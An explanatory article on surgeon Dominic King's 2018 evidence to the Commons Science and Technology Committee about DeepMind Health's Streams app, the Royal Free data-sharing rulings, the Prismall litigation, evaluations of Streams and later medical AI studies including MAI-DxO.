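# Dominic King's evidence to Parliament on AI in the NHS

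## What evidence did Dominic King give, and what lay behind it?

On 16 January 2018, Dominic King, a surgeon and the clinical lead of DeepMind Health, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on the use of algorithms in healthcare. DeepMind Health was part of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owned. The committee is a select committee, a group of MPs that investigates a subject, questions witnesses and publishes a report to which the government replies.

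The inquiry, "Algorithms in decision-making" (House of Commons paper HC 351), covered much more than medicine. UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) lists witnesses including the Royal Statistical Society, the campaign group Liberty, Microsoft, Twitter, the credit-data company Experian and Durham Constabulary. Norman Lamb chaired the single session on healthcare, which covered questions 208 to 293 of the inquiry.

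King appeared with three other witnesses, who introduce themselves at the start of the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). Ian Hudson was chief executive of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, including software with a medical purpose. Harry Hemingway, a professor at University College London, did research using health records and told the MPs that he represented no specific organisation. Eleonora Harwich was head of digital and tech innovation at the think tank Reform and had just co-written a paper on AI in the NHS. King was the only witness speaking for a company, and the only one with a contract that the MPs wanted explained. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had ruled on the data sharing under that contract six months earlier, and she appeared before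 the same committee a week after King.

King told the MPs that he had spent nearly 15 years in clinical practice and had worked as an academic general surgeon at Imperial College London until he joined DeepMind two years earlier. He had led research on patient safety, particularly the harm caused by poor technology in hospitals. He described his job at DeepMind as ensuring that clinicians and patients led its health projects and that strong clinical evidence backed them. He did not mention in his introduction that he had also been an entrepreneur. According to a speaker's biography, CogX's *Dominic King*, he co-founded Hark, a digital health company that came out of Imperial and that Google and DeepMind acquired in 2016.

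### How Streams worked

The contract concerned Streams, an app that warned hospital staff of possible acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage that is often preventable or treatable if caught early. King put deaths from the condition at about 40,000 a year in England alone and said a quarter of cases were entirely preventable.

The hospital laboratory used an ordinary blood test to measure creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Software then applied a rule that the NHS already used, comparing the new result with the patient's earlier ones. A rise to at least one and a half times the earlier level counted as a possible kidney injury, and larger rises marked more severe stages. Streams sent the resulting alert to a clinician's phone, where the clinician could also look at the patient's other results and decide whether to go to the bedside. The new part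 was the delivery, since without such an app an abnormal result could sit in a computer system until somebody looked it up.

King was emphatic that none of this involved AI. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Streams put into operation a "rules-based, simple, unsophisticated algorithm" that had existed for years. Much of the public suspicion rested on the idea that DeepMind was training AI on the hospital's records, which it was not doing in the case of Streams. The app did need some past records, because the rule compares a patient's new blood test result with earlier ones. The NHS rule looks back a year at most, but the hospital supplied records going back five years.

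### The Royal Free arrangement

According to King, the idea came from a team of clinicians at the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, who approached DeepMind about kidney injury about three years before the hearing. On 30 September 2015 the trust signed an information sharing agreement. The list of contracts attached to a letter from the trust's medical director, Powis (2016), shows that the agreement was with Google UK Limited rather than DeepMind itself.

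Under the agreement, DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy describes them as identifiable records of people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, together with data from the trust's existing electronic records system. Processing began on 18 November 2015. DeepMind was then testing whether the Streams app was clinically safe, and no doctor was using it to treat patients. The trust and DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding on 28 January 2016.

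Patients learned about the data sharing from the press. Kwon recounts in *Google's DeepMind, UK's NHS Criticized for Sharing Data* that *New Scientist* revealed its scale in 2016. In June 2016, the privacy campaign group medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and to the National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advises the health service on the use of patients' information.

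The trust defended this as direct care rather than research, meaning that it used a patient's data to treat that patient. Hospitals generally rely on implied consent for direct care, because someone who comes for treatment can be assumed to accept that staff will look at their records. In a letter to Caldicott, Royal Free London (2016) called the app's function "uniquely and specifically tied to the provision of direct care". The trust argued that Streams differed from tools that search a whole population's data for trends, because its purpose would stay the same even as the patients changed from day to day. This defence is weakest for the testing phase, because an app that no clinician is yet using does not treat anybody.

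In November 2016 the trust ended the agreement with Google UK and signed new ones with DeepMind directly. Its privacy impact assessment for Streams, a document that sets out the risks to the people whose data a project uses, was dated 17 November 2016, a day short of a year after the processing started. In February 2017 Caldicott took the view that the earlier transfer of data to develop the app had rested on an "inappropriate legal basis", as quoted in medConfidential's press release, *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017).

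The ICO published its finding on 3 July 2017. Its announcement, the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), was that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998 when it provided the details of around 1.6 million patients to DeepMind. The Act set out eight principles, and Denham's letter to the trust alleged breaches of four, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017), identified as the first, third, sixth and seventh. Set beside the findings that Inside Privacy summarised, they come to this:

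- Principle 1 required fair and lawful processing. The ICO did not accept that the safety testing was direct care, so the argument from implied consent fell, and the trust had not adequately told patients what was happening.
- Principle 3 forbade excessive data. The trust had not shown that testing the app made it necessary and proportionate to hand over 1.6 million records.
- Principle 6 protected people's rights over their data, among them the right to object. Patients who did not know about the processing could not use it.
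- Principle 7 dealt with security, which included proper control over anyone handling data on the trust's behalf. The 2015 agreement did not do enough to keep the data to the minimum or to hold the processing to a limited purpose.

Denham judged fairness by what a patient would have expected. She wrote in the letter that somebody who had gone to the Royal Free's accident and emergency department would not expect a third party to have their data to test a new mobile app. The trade publication Digital Health quoted her conclusion that the processing was "neither fair nor transparent".

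The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000, but instead asked it to sign an undertaking, which is a formal promise. The trust was to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, set out how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an audit of the trial that the Commissioner could publish. The app, Streams, stayed in use, and the law firm A&O Shearman noted that the undertaking let it keep using the data while the trust put the required measures in place.

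The ICO addressed all of this to the Royal Free and none of it to DeepMind, because the duties under the 1998 Act fell on the data controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used. A data processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Denham accepted that the trust was the controller and DeepMind the processor. Her decision settled who was legally responsible and was not a finding that DeepMind had behaved well.

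DeepMind did not read it as an acquittal either. In a statement the same day, DeepMind (2017) stressed its role as a data processor but admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data. Digital Health's report on the statement linked it to King and Mustafa Suleyman, the company's co-founder. King was therefore already associated with an apology of sorts when he gave evidence to the Commons six months later, though he still defended the project to MPs as direct care.

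### The rest of the parliamentary record

King's only known evidence to Parliament is from the session of 16 January 2018. His name appears once in the UK Parliament list of witnesses for the algorithms inquiry, on that date. Written evidence or an appearance at a later inquiry could still add to the record. One candidate is the Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into personalised medicine and AI, *Innovation in the NHS*, which opened on 3 March 2026.

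Neither King nor anyone else from DeepMind is among the witnesses in the *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. That committee is the most likely place to look for him, as it was taking evidence in the same months. Its members visited the company on 13 September 2017, but not for an evidence session. Their report, *AI in the UK*, includes a note of the visit in an appendix.

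The peers heard about DeepMind's work in the NHS mostly from Julian Huppert, at a session on healthcare on 21 November 2017. Huppert chaired the Independent Review Panel for DeepMind Health, a group of outsiders the company had asked to scrutinise it, so he was unusually well informed but not quite neutral. One question that the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2017) had announced beforehand was how the trust and DeepMind had determined the value of the 1.6 million records. The committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, said he believed the arrangement had valued the records at £1.6 million. Huppert told him that 1.6 million was the number of records, and that he was not sure anyone had formally valued them.

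Huppert said that the Royal Free got five years' free use of Streams, and DeepMind got feedback from doctors and nurses on how the system worked. Like King, he said that Streams only applied the NHS algorithm and that nobody had used the data to train AI. Although DeepMind had set up his panel, he was blunt on the legal question. He told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that there had been "serious problems with that deal", and he thought the assumption of direct care had been an error. DeepMind had assumed that the transfer was in order if an NHS body said it was. It had since hired its own specialists in NHS information governance so that it could form its own view. Huppert considered the revised Royal Free contract definitely better than the first, and a newer one in Somerset better still.

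He also speculated that the muddle began because DeepMind had expected NHS data to be far more usable. He imagined the company asking what format the data were in and being told they were in a pile of paper. This fits with DeepMind's admission that it had underestimated the NHS.

The other witnesses were more worried about money than about the law. Nicola Perrin, head of the Understanding Patient Data programme at the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, said people were suspicious of Google and DeepMind Health partly because the companies had not made their business model clear. Huppert did not dispute this and said his panel would concentrate on the business model in its next annual report. Sobia Raza of the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, said it was not clear how the benefits of a deal struck by a single hospital would reach the rest of the NHS. The Bishop of Oxford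 then asked whether separate trusts were making separate deals with separate companies, over datasets of very uneven value. Perrin said this was "absolutely the situation".

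## What did he tell MPs about patient consent and the value of NHS data?

Norman Lamb raised consent early. He said the Royal Free had given DeepMind free access to 1.6 million identifiable records without patients' consent, and asked whether such a deal could ever be right. King started to explain how dangerous kidney injury is, but Lamb interrupted to say he understood the value of the partnership and was asking about its failures.

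King told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the ICO had directed its findings at the trust, but that DeepMind would "take our share of blame for those failings". The two failings he named were using patient data to test the software and not telling patients what was happening to their records. He said patients had a right to know.

He conceded much less on consent itself. He said that Streams was direct care, not an AI research project, and that hospitals mostly do not ask patients to opt in or out of the software behind a CT scanner or a laboratory system, because that would be unsafe. In any case, he said, the decision had been the Royal Free's, as data controller.

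This comparison is fair for an app already in use, because an alert about a patient's failing kidneys shouldn't depend on whether the patient gave explicit consent. It fits less well with the 2015 deal Lamb was asking about, because doctors did not start using Streams on patients until early 2017.

### Whether testing counts as direct care

King knew about this gap, and he gave MPs a shorter version of an apology he had already signed. Six months before the hearing, Suleyman and King (2017) had acknowledged in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that the ICO and the National Data Guardian both objected to the testing. They also admitted that the first contract should have been more detailed and that DeepMind should have publicised the work from the start.

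The usual NHS definition of direct care came from an earlier review by Caldicott, the National Data Guardian. Caldicott (2016), in *Request for information*, passed on a reply in which she had quoted it to Huppert, the chairman of DeepMind's review panel. The definition covers the prevention, investigation and treatment of illness in "an identified individual", and includes assuring safe care through local audit. A defender of the trust could cite that last part, since checking that an app is safe resembles assuring safe care. Huppert's panel thought the wording left a grey area. The hospital was storing a baseline for many people in case they came back, and the panel suggested a third category for such cases, with stricter duties such as logging every access and notifying patients.

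Caldicott did not think it was grey. She told the trust in December 2016, in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (National Data Guardian, 2016), that developing new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product will provide it. Powis (2016) replied for the trust within a week that it had used identifiable data only to test Streams and never to develop it. Caldicott answered in February 2017 that nobody could rely on an app under test for patient care, so any help it gave to patients was secondary to the purpose of the transfer. The National Data Guardian (2018) later repeated this passage.

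Denham, at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reached the same result under data protection law. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* quotes her letter, which said the trust had not "properly evidenced a condition for processing" that would remove the need for patients' informed consent. King's point that hospitals do not normally ask for consent therefore assumed that the trust did not need it, which Denham had rejected. She also disputed that there had been a hard choice to make. In the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, she called the shortcomings avoidable and said the trust could fix them and carry on with its work.

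After the hearing, an audit by the law firm Linklaters, which the ICO had required, gave King's side some support. It concluded in May 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful and that testing could count as an aspect of direct care. In *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, King (2018) discussed the audit's three recommendations for DeepMind, one of which was that the trust should end the January 2016 memorandum of understanding. He did not discuss the point about direct care.

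Linklaters' audit had asked whether sharing the data would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, argued in a letter to Denham that confidentiality depends instead on what the patient would reasonably expect. She added that the main case behind the audit's test concerned anonymised data and predated the Human Rights Act coming into force. medConfidential complained that the audit never explained why DeepMind needed 1.6 million records. Caldicott seems to have the better legal argument, though she pointed out herself that only a court can rule on the common law of confidence. The ICO closed its case in July 2019. Royal Free London quotes it as having no outstanding concerns about the "current processing" of data in Streams, which does not cover the testing.

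King's position was stronger on the live app than on the testing, but the live app also raised doubts. In October 2017 an ICO policy officer emailed the office of the National Data Guardian to ask whether implied consent could cover it. Most of the more than one million people in the system would never have a decision made about their care as a result, because that would happen only if they came back to hospital and had a blood test. Caldicott's office later suggested that organisations running similar searches of whole populations should consider whether they could leave out people with a minimal chance of benefiting.

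His other claim, that this was not an AI research project, fits what DeepMind is known to have done with the records but fits less well with what the company had planned. Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024), in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, record that Google and DeepMind applied in October 2015 for ethics approval to use machine learning to predict acute kidney injury. They got it in November but, according to their own evidence, did not pursue the wider project it belonged to. The first agreement also entitled them to use the data for purposes beyond direct care, and the parties to the 2016 memorandum anticipated a broad research collaboration. The ethics application, the agreement's terms and the memorandum did not come up at the hearing.

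### What the courts decided

In *Prismall v Google*, Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million patients, seeking compensation for misuse of private information. Mrs Justice Heather Williams dismissed the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld her decision on 11 December 2024.

He lost because he brought the claim on behalf of a whole class. English court rules allow this only if everyone in the class has "the same interest", and both sides accepted that each of the 1.6 million people therefore needed a realistic prospect of winning. The judges had to test the weakest case the class could contain, such as someone who went to hospital once, briefly, for something trivial, and then made the visit public. That person could hardly expect the visit to stay private, and if their claim fails, the whole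 class fails with it. BCLP's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions* (2025) quotes the court's remark that a class claim of this kind is "always going to be very difficult to bring".

Sharp and colleagues did not decide whether individual patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if patients brought them in time. The judges also noted that the trust had not used section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which allows confidential records to be shared without consent in certain circumstances. Google and DeepMind won the case, but no court has endorsed King's view that this was direct care.

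The judges also did not settle how many patients' data the companies had used in testing. The companies said 200 to 300, while Prismall's barrister, relying on the ICO's letter, said all 1.6 million. If the companies are right, it is harder to see why the trust had to hand over the rest of the records before testing was finished.

### Consent for research

King treated research separately, telling the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that researchers can broadly use "anonymised or depersonalised data" without asking each patient. He thought most people found this sensible. But the phrase covers two kinds of data. Nobody can trace truly anonymous data back to a person, while de-identified records, which have had names and other direct identifiers removed, may still be traceable.

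Darren Jones, one of the MPs, raised this distinction later in the session. He asked whether a hospital should have sought a different kind of consent at the start if a patient agrees to anonymous research and the hospital then re-identifies the record to treat them. Hemingway, the health-data researcher, said he did not think there was a clear answer, and King did not offer one. Hemingway was more worried about the health service failing to share data, which he argued was causing deaths that never made the headlines.

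King's long-term aim was dynamic consent, in which patients can change their permissions as the uses of their data change. He called it "where we would all like to get to" but very difficult at that point. In the meantime, he wanted hospitals and companies to explain themselves better. DeepMind had put leaflets in wards and sent people to talk to the public in shopping centres and on the streets of Somerset, where another hospital was preparing to use Streams. When an MP asked whether this was now a gold standard, King said no. He also asked those present how many knew which companies processed their data at their local hospital, and guessed that very few did.

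People were still raising that question in 2026. In *National Data Guardian statement on NHS Federated Data Platform data access*, Byrne (2026) responded to a campaign called Not With My NHS Data, whose supporters objected to outside contractors having access to identifiable patient information in a national NHS data system. So many people had written to her office that she could not answer them individually. Telling patients more, as King proposed, helps them to object but does not settle what should happen when they do.

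### Verifiable Data Audit

King's more original answer to the problem of trust was a technical project at DeepMind called Verifiable Data Audit, which he brought up twice. It was meant to give hospitals, regulators and eventually patients "cryptographic proof" of how their data were being used. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) had announced the project ten months earlier.

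DeepMind already kept logs and planned to make them impossible to alter unnoticed. Each time its systems handled a piece of patient data, they would add an entry recording the time, what they did and why, for example that they had checked a blood test against the NHS rule for kidney injury. Hospital staff would be able to search the entries in real time and set alarms for unusual activity.

The protection comes from hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from data. Changing even one character of the data produces a completely different hash. DeepMind intended to arrange its hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. For a log with four entries, the computer hashes each entry, combines the first two hashes into one and the last two into another, then combines those into a single hash at the top. If somebody later rewrites the third entry, its hash changes,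 and so do the hash for that pair and the one at the top. A hospital that had kept the original top hash would see that it no longer matched. The hospital needs its own copy because a company holding the only one could rebuild the tree around the altered entry.

King told MPs that his engineers did not like to call this blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. Like blockchain, it keeps a record that nobody can secretly change, but it does not need thousands of computers to agree on the contents, because a hospital or a national body can do the checking. *Improving the auditability of access to data requests* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) describes a working log of data requests that researchers built with Trillian, the open-source software DeepMind planned to use. Users and auditors could detect attempts to tamper with requests or delete them.

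Unlogged access is harder to detect. Matching hashes prove that nobody has changed the log's entries, but they cannot prove that no other program is reading the data without leaving an entry, as Suleyman and Laurie acknowledged under the heading "No blind spots". To rule that out, DeepMind would have needed mathematical proofs about its software and expert audits of its code and data centres. It was also interested in ways of guaranteeing the hardware. Hashes also cannot show whether the reason somebody recorded was the true one.

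King did not mention a more basic limit of the technology. A perfect log of the Royal Free testing would have recorded that DeepMind used patient records to test Streams, which everybody involved already accepted. Denham objected that the trust lacked a proper legal basis for this use and had not told patients. King said the technology would help DeepMind show that it followed its contracts, but at the Royal Free the first contract was part of the problem.

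DeepMind had hoped to have the first pieces of the audit log running in 2017. In January 2018 King still described it as something "we are working on". *DeepMind Health*, an account by IF, a design firm that DeepMind hired, lists developing the audit as a service among the challenges the firm took on. It is unclear whether any hospital ever used the log. It was first meant to cover the Streams app at the Royal Free, which had stopped using Streams by the end of January 2023.

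### Who was to gain from the data

Lamb also asked whether DeepMind accepted that the NHS should benefit financially when companies profited from its data. King told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it did, and that the NHS could receive free products, help in building its own abilities, or a share of revenue or intellectual property. He said some countries also charged companies for data, but he was not recommending that for the UK.

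Jones then asked whether it had been right for the Royal Free to offer its data for free. King replied that the data was used for direct care. He said that hundreds of companies already supplied the NHS with software of this kind, and that DeepMind was not taking the data to develop algorithms to sell elsewhere. This is a decent answer if Streams was an ordinary software service, since hospitals do not normally charge suppliers for handling the records that their products display. King accepted that different terms should apply to research, and his main example was Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

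DeepMind was using scans from Moorfields to train AI to detect eye disease. It used supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. The NHS had no scans labelled in the detail required, pixel by pixel. After the hospital transferred its data, cleaning and labelling it took many months. DeepMind paid for this work but claimed no ownership of the labelled scans, which Moorfields could share with other researchers. King said that anybody who could improve on DeepMind's algorithms should have every right to do so.

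Moorfields would also get free use of any product from the research, either for a set number of years or permanently. DeepMind would consider how to share any revenue, but King gave no percentage. He expected clinical studies to take a couple of years to show whether the algorithms were useful to patients. The labelled dataset was the only benefit the hospital already had.

King was most reluctant about intellectual property. He said that talks with partners had been more about sharing revenue, because DeepMind's algorithms were general and it also used them in many projects outside health. Jones took this to mean that the company would train its algorithms on NHS data and then make its money elsewhere. King said it was the other way round, and that DeepMind was bringing its progress in other fields into health.

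That is a good reason for DeepMind to keep the general learning method, which Moorfields did not invent, but a weaker one for keeping all the rights in a system trained to read eye scans. Such a system combines the method with a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit the hospital's scans, and those numbers would not exist without the scans. King had just told Jones that "algorithms are valueless without data". A contract could give the company the method and the hospital a stake in the trained system, but nobody at the hearing explored this.

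Jones was not persuaded. He said that when he worked in commerce, before becoming an MP, it would have been very odd to advise a client to give away something so valuable in return for benefits that nobody had clearly defined. Hemingway thought it somewhat premature to argue over the profits from products that might not work. That is partly fair, but hospitals were already signing agreements, and a trust that waits until a product is shown to work will be negotiating after it has handed over the data. Hudson of the MHRA pointed to a non-financial benefit, saying that researchers had used a long-standing set of anonymised GP records to refute the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

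King said that one hospital's data were not enough for good medical AI, because the patients at St Mary's in Paddington, where he used to work, are very different from those in the north-west of England. This suggests that single hospitals are badly placed to bargain, since developers need large datasets from many places and a lone trust cannot negotiate for the value that comes from pooling them. Hemingway strongly favoured a national framework. King was open to a more central conversation, though he thought some projects would be fine to run locally.

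In its May 2018 report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, the committee leaned towards Jones's view. It urged the government to negotiate for the value of its data, including NHS data, rather than simply accept what developers offered in return for access. It also wanted a standard procurement model for partnerships with developers, because public bodies were already making deals without comprehensive national guidance.

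## What benefits did he claim for patients, and what did later studies find?

When Lamb asked where algorithms would bring the biggest gains, King told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that there was "quite a lot of hype". He said he would struggle to name one advanced AI system that health services had deployed at scale and that had robust clinical evidence. Doctors and nurses had used simpler algorithms for years, for instance to interpret heart traces, but many of these raised false alarms or missed disease.

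King thought AI could improve outcomes and cut costs by catching deterioration earlier, finding disease sooner on scans and helping to discover drugs. But he thought the NHS first had to deal with its paper prescriptions, pagers and fax machines. He had carried a pager as a junior doctor 15 years earlier, and he said staff in almost every NHS hospital still did. He presented Streams, the kidney alert app, as part of this groundwork.

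Hemingway gave the MPs a good way to judge such claims, asking them to imagine a pyramid with thousands of published medical algorithms at the bottom, because algorithms are easy to develop. Very few of them are valid, meaning that they work in practice. Clinicians use only a tiny proportion, and at the top are the few that are useful because they make patients healthier. He said that AI researchers were mostly asking whether the computer did better than the human, which does not show whether patients lived longer or suffered less.

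King agreed that evidence should decide, but he did not always separate these steps. He said the difference between 96% and 99% accuracy was huge in healthcare, and that reaching 99% would make algorithms useful. On Hemingway's pyramid, accuracy shows only that an algorithm is valid. An accurate warning does not help a patient whose doctor already knows about the problem, or whose condition nobody can treat.

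### What King claimed for Streams

When the MP Stephen Metcalfe asked whether Streams worked, King spoke of "incredibly promising early signs". He said that stories of patients receiving faster care came in every day, and that nurses at the Royal Free reported the app saved them up to two hours a day. Researchers at University College London were evaluating Streams, and he expected a peer-reviewed paper by mid-2018.

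He acknowledged that this evidence was weak, saying that scientists do not like to talk about anecdotes and that he would rather have come with a paper in *The Lancet*. He thought that getting alerts to senior clinicians faster should improve outcomes, "but only the evidence will tell us that".

DeepMind (2017) had published the two-hour figure almost a year earlier, in February 2017, when the hospital had only just started using the app. The figure was an estimate by "some of the nurses", and the company called it an early indicator.

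### What the evaluations found

The results came out in July 2019, a year later than King had expected. He and Suleyman were among the co-authors. Two of the papers compared the Royal Free Hospital with Barnet, a hospital in the same trust that did not have Streams. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) covered patients who already had a kidney injury when they reached the emergency department. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) covered those who developed one in hospital.

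Both papers compared May to September 2017, when Streams was in use, with May 2016 to January 2017. The comparison with Barnet matters because hospitals improve for many reasons, and a change that also happened there, without Streams, can't be attributed to it.

The main outcome was whether a patient's kidneys had recovered by the time the patient left hospital. The researchers counted a recovery if creatinine, the waste product measured in the blood test, was no more than 120% of the patient's normal level. Streams made no detectable difference. The odds of recovery after its introduction were 1.03 times the earlier odds for emergency patients and 1.00 times for inpatients. The margins of error were wide, at 0.56 to 1.87 and 0.58 to 1.71, so the studies could not rule out a benefit.

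Most of the other clinical outcomes did not improve either. Among emergency patients, the odds of dying within 30 days fell by more than half, but the fall was just short of statistical significance and the comparison with Barnet did not confirm it. Among inpatients, the estimated odds rose slightly.

Cardiac arrests at the Royal Free fell by about 45%, but they also fell at Barnet, and the difference between the two hospitals was not significant. The count excluded patients with a formal order not to resuscitate them. Staff told the researchers that Streams prompted earlier conversations about the end of life, so some of the fall may reflect more of these orders rather than more lives saved.

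The hospital's clearest gain was a lower average cost per admission, which fell by £2,123 more at the Royal Free than at Barnet, with an uncertainty range of £222 to £4,024. This figure excluded the cost of the technology, and Connell and colleagues estimated that the scheme would save money overall only if the technology cost less than about £1,600 per admission. They were unsure where the savings came from. They named shorter stays as a main contributor, but another analysis in the same paper found that stays had become longer at both hospitals.

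The evidence better supported King's claims about speed. Specialists looked at half of the emergency alerts within 11.5 minutes and half of the inpatient alerts within 14. In a review of emergency patients' notes, Connell and colleagues found that the share of kidney injuries that staff failed to recognise fell from 12.4% (33 of 266) to 3.3% (8 of 242). The typical time to deal with drugs that were harming a patient's kidneys fell from 207.5 minutes to 145. But the researchers compared these results only with the Royal Free's own past, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons with Barnet.

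Nobody timed the claimed saving of two hours a day. The closest support comes from *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)* (Connell, Black and colleagues, 2019), which reports interviews with 19 members of staff. One kidney doctor thought being able to look up results anywhere must save "at least a couple of hours in a day", but was not sure anyone could measure it. A nurse said the app had definitely saved lives.

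Some junior staff said Streams gave them more work. One kidney doctor wanted to get rid of "all the nonsense alerts", which came from the NHS rule that Streams applied. The Royal Free had 2,254 alerts between May and September 2017, from which 919 episodes of kidney injury were confirmed, although some of the other alerts may have been repeats about the same patient. Kidney doctors also worried about who was responsible for patients under another team's care whom they had not been asked to see.

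### Why faster alerts may not have helped

King reasoned that faster alerts would lead to faster treatment and so to healthier patients. Faster alerts do seem to have sped up at least some treatments at the Royal Free. The weak point may be the blood test, because creatinine can take hours or even days to rise after the kidneys are injured. An alert that reaches a phone within minutes may still come too late to prevent the damage.

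There are other explanations. Before Streams arrived, the Royal Free was already doing fairly well, with about 15% of these patients dying within 30 days, against 18.1% nationally. Barnet was running its own programmes to improve the care of sepsis and of deteriorating patients, which could have hidden a real benefit from Streams. The study was also short and covered one hospital with the app, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

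Even a clear benefit would have been hard to attribute to the app alone, because the evaluation tested Streams together with a specialist response team and a treatment protocol. The Royal Free had introduced the three together because an earlier randomised trial found that text-message alerts about kidney injury did not improve care.

King deserves credit for how the evaluation was done. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that researchers should publish their plans in advance and their results whether positive or negative. The team published its protocol in 2017 and then reported results that gave little support for the product.

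### The withdrawal of Streams

Google took over DeepMind's health team in 2019 and confirmed in August 2021 that it would shut Streams down. Business Insider's *Google is pulling the plug on Streams* (2021) linked the closure to the break-up of Google's health division. But Google told Olsen, in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*, that it had made the decision before the reorganisation because it wanted to concentrate on a single clinical tool, Care Studio. Care Studio helps clinicians search health records and was then on trial in American hospitals.

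Nearly all the NHS trusts that had used Streams had reportedly stopped by then, though the Royal Free kept it for longer. King had described Streams to MPs as a critical service. It reached the level of use on Hemingway's pyramid, then lost it without anyone having shown that it made patients healthier.

Imperial College Healthcare, a trust with five hospitals in north-west London, began using Streams in February 2019, starting with surgeons at St Mary's. HDR UK, the national health-data institute that Hemingway had promoted at the hearing, described plans for a study across all five hospitals once enough clinicians were using the app. This second evaluation might have settled more than the first, but it is unclear whether the trust ever reached that stage.

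### The three research projects

King also mentioned three AI research projects, which he said were at a very early stage. All three produced published results.

The first results came from the Moorfields project. In *Nature Medicine* in August 2018, De Fauw and colleagues described a system that read three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommended how urgently a patient needed to see a specialist. It made the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of 997 patients, an error rate similar to that of the best two of eight specialists who looked at the same scans. The test used stored scans, and it is unclear whether the system ever guided patients' care at Moorfields.

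At University College London Hospitals, DeepMind worked on planning radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Before treatment, a specialist has to outline the healthy organs near the tumour so that the radiation can avoid them, which can take hours. In a 2018 preprint, later published in a journal in 2021, Nikolov and colleagues found that their system outlined most of the 21 organs tested about as accurately as experts. Other companies' software of this kind did reach patients. In 2023 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments, recommended nine such products for use while hospitals gathered more evidence, but Google's was not among them.

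The mammography work with Imperial led to a paper in *Nature* by McKinney and colleagues in January 2020. On stored mammograms from about 26,000 British women, the system's false-alarm rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of the first specialist to read each image, and its rate of missed cancers was 2.7 points lower. It did no worse than the NHS's usual practice of having two specialists read every mammogram. The paper could not show what would happen to women if a screening service relied on the system. Google licensed the technology to the American company iCAD in 2022.

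### Randomised trials in breast screening

Medical AI has come closest to the top of Hemingway's pyramid in breast screening, though with another company's software. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. The software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores.

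In 2025 the researchers reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the ordinary group, while radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Detecting more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and were often missed at the earlier one.

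The trial's results on interval cancers, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results met the trial's aim of showing that AI screening was no worse. This is much stronger evidence than anything King could have cited in 2018. It does not yet show that fewer women die, which would take many more years of follow-up. In February 2025 the UK government announced its own trial, EDITH, to test several AI systems on nearly 700,000 women in the NHS screening programme.

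### MAI-DxO

King has since helped to build an advanced AI system that can be judged by his own standard. Fortune (2025) gives his title as vice-president of health at Microsoft AI, which Suleyman now runs. In June 2025 King and Nori (2025) announced the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. The announcement's title contrasts with his warning to MPs about hype. King also co-wrote the preprint on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, which has 15 authors.

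MAI-DxO uses existing language models to simulate a panel of doctors working through a case together. It starts with limited information, decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its theories as it learns more. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises of this kind. According to the 2025 announcement, the system solved up to 85% of them, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians.

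*Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, with slightly different figures. According to the Korean news report *"Better than a doctor"* (Park, 2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the cases. Doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and the internet. The 36% figure is a fairer comparison, because a doctor with a baffling patient would look things up. By that comparison, the system was right about 2.3 times as often as doctors. On a separate set of cases from an American emergency department, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

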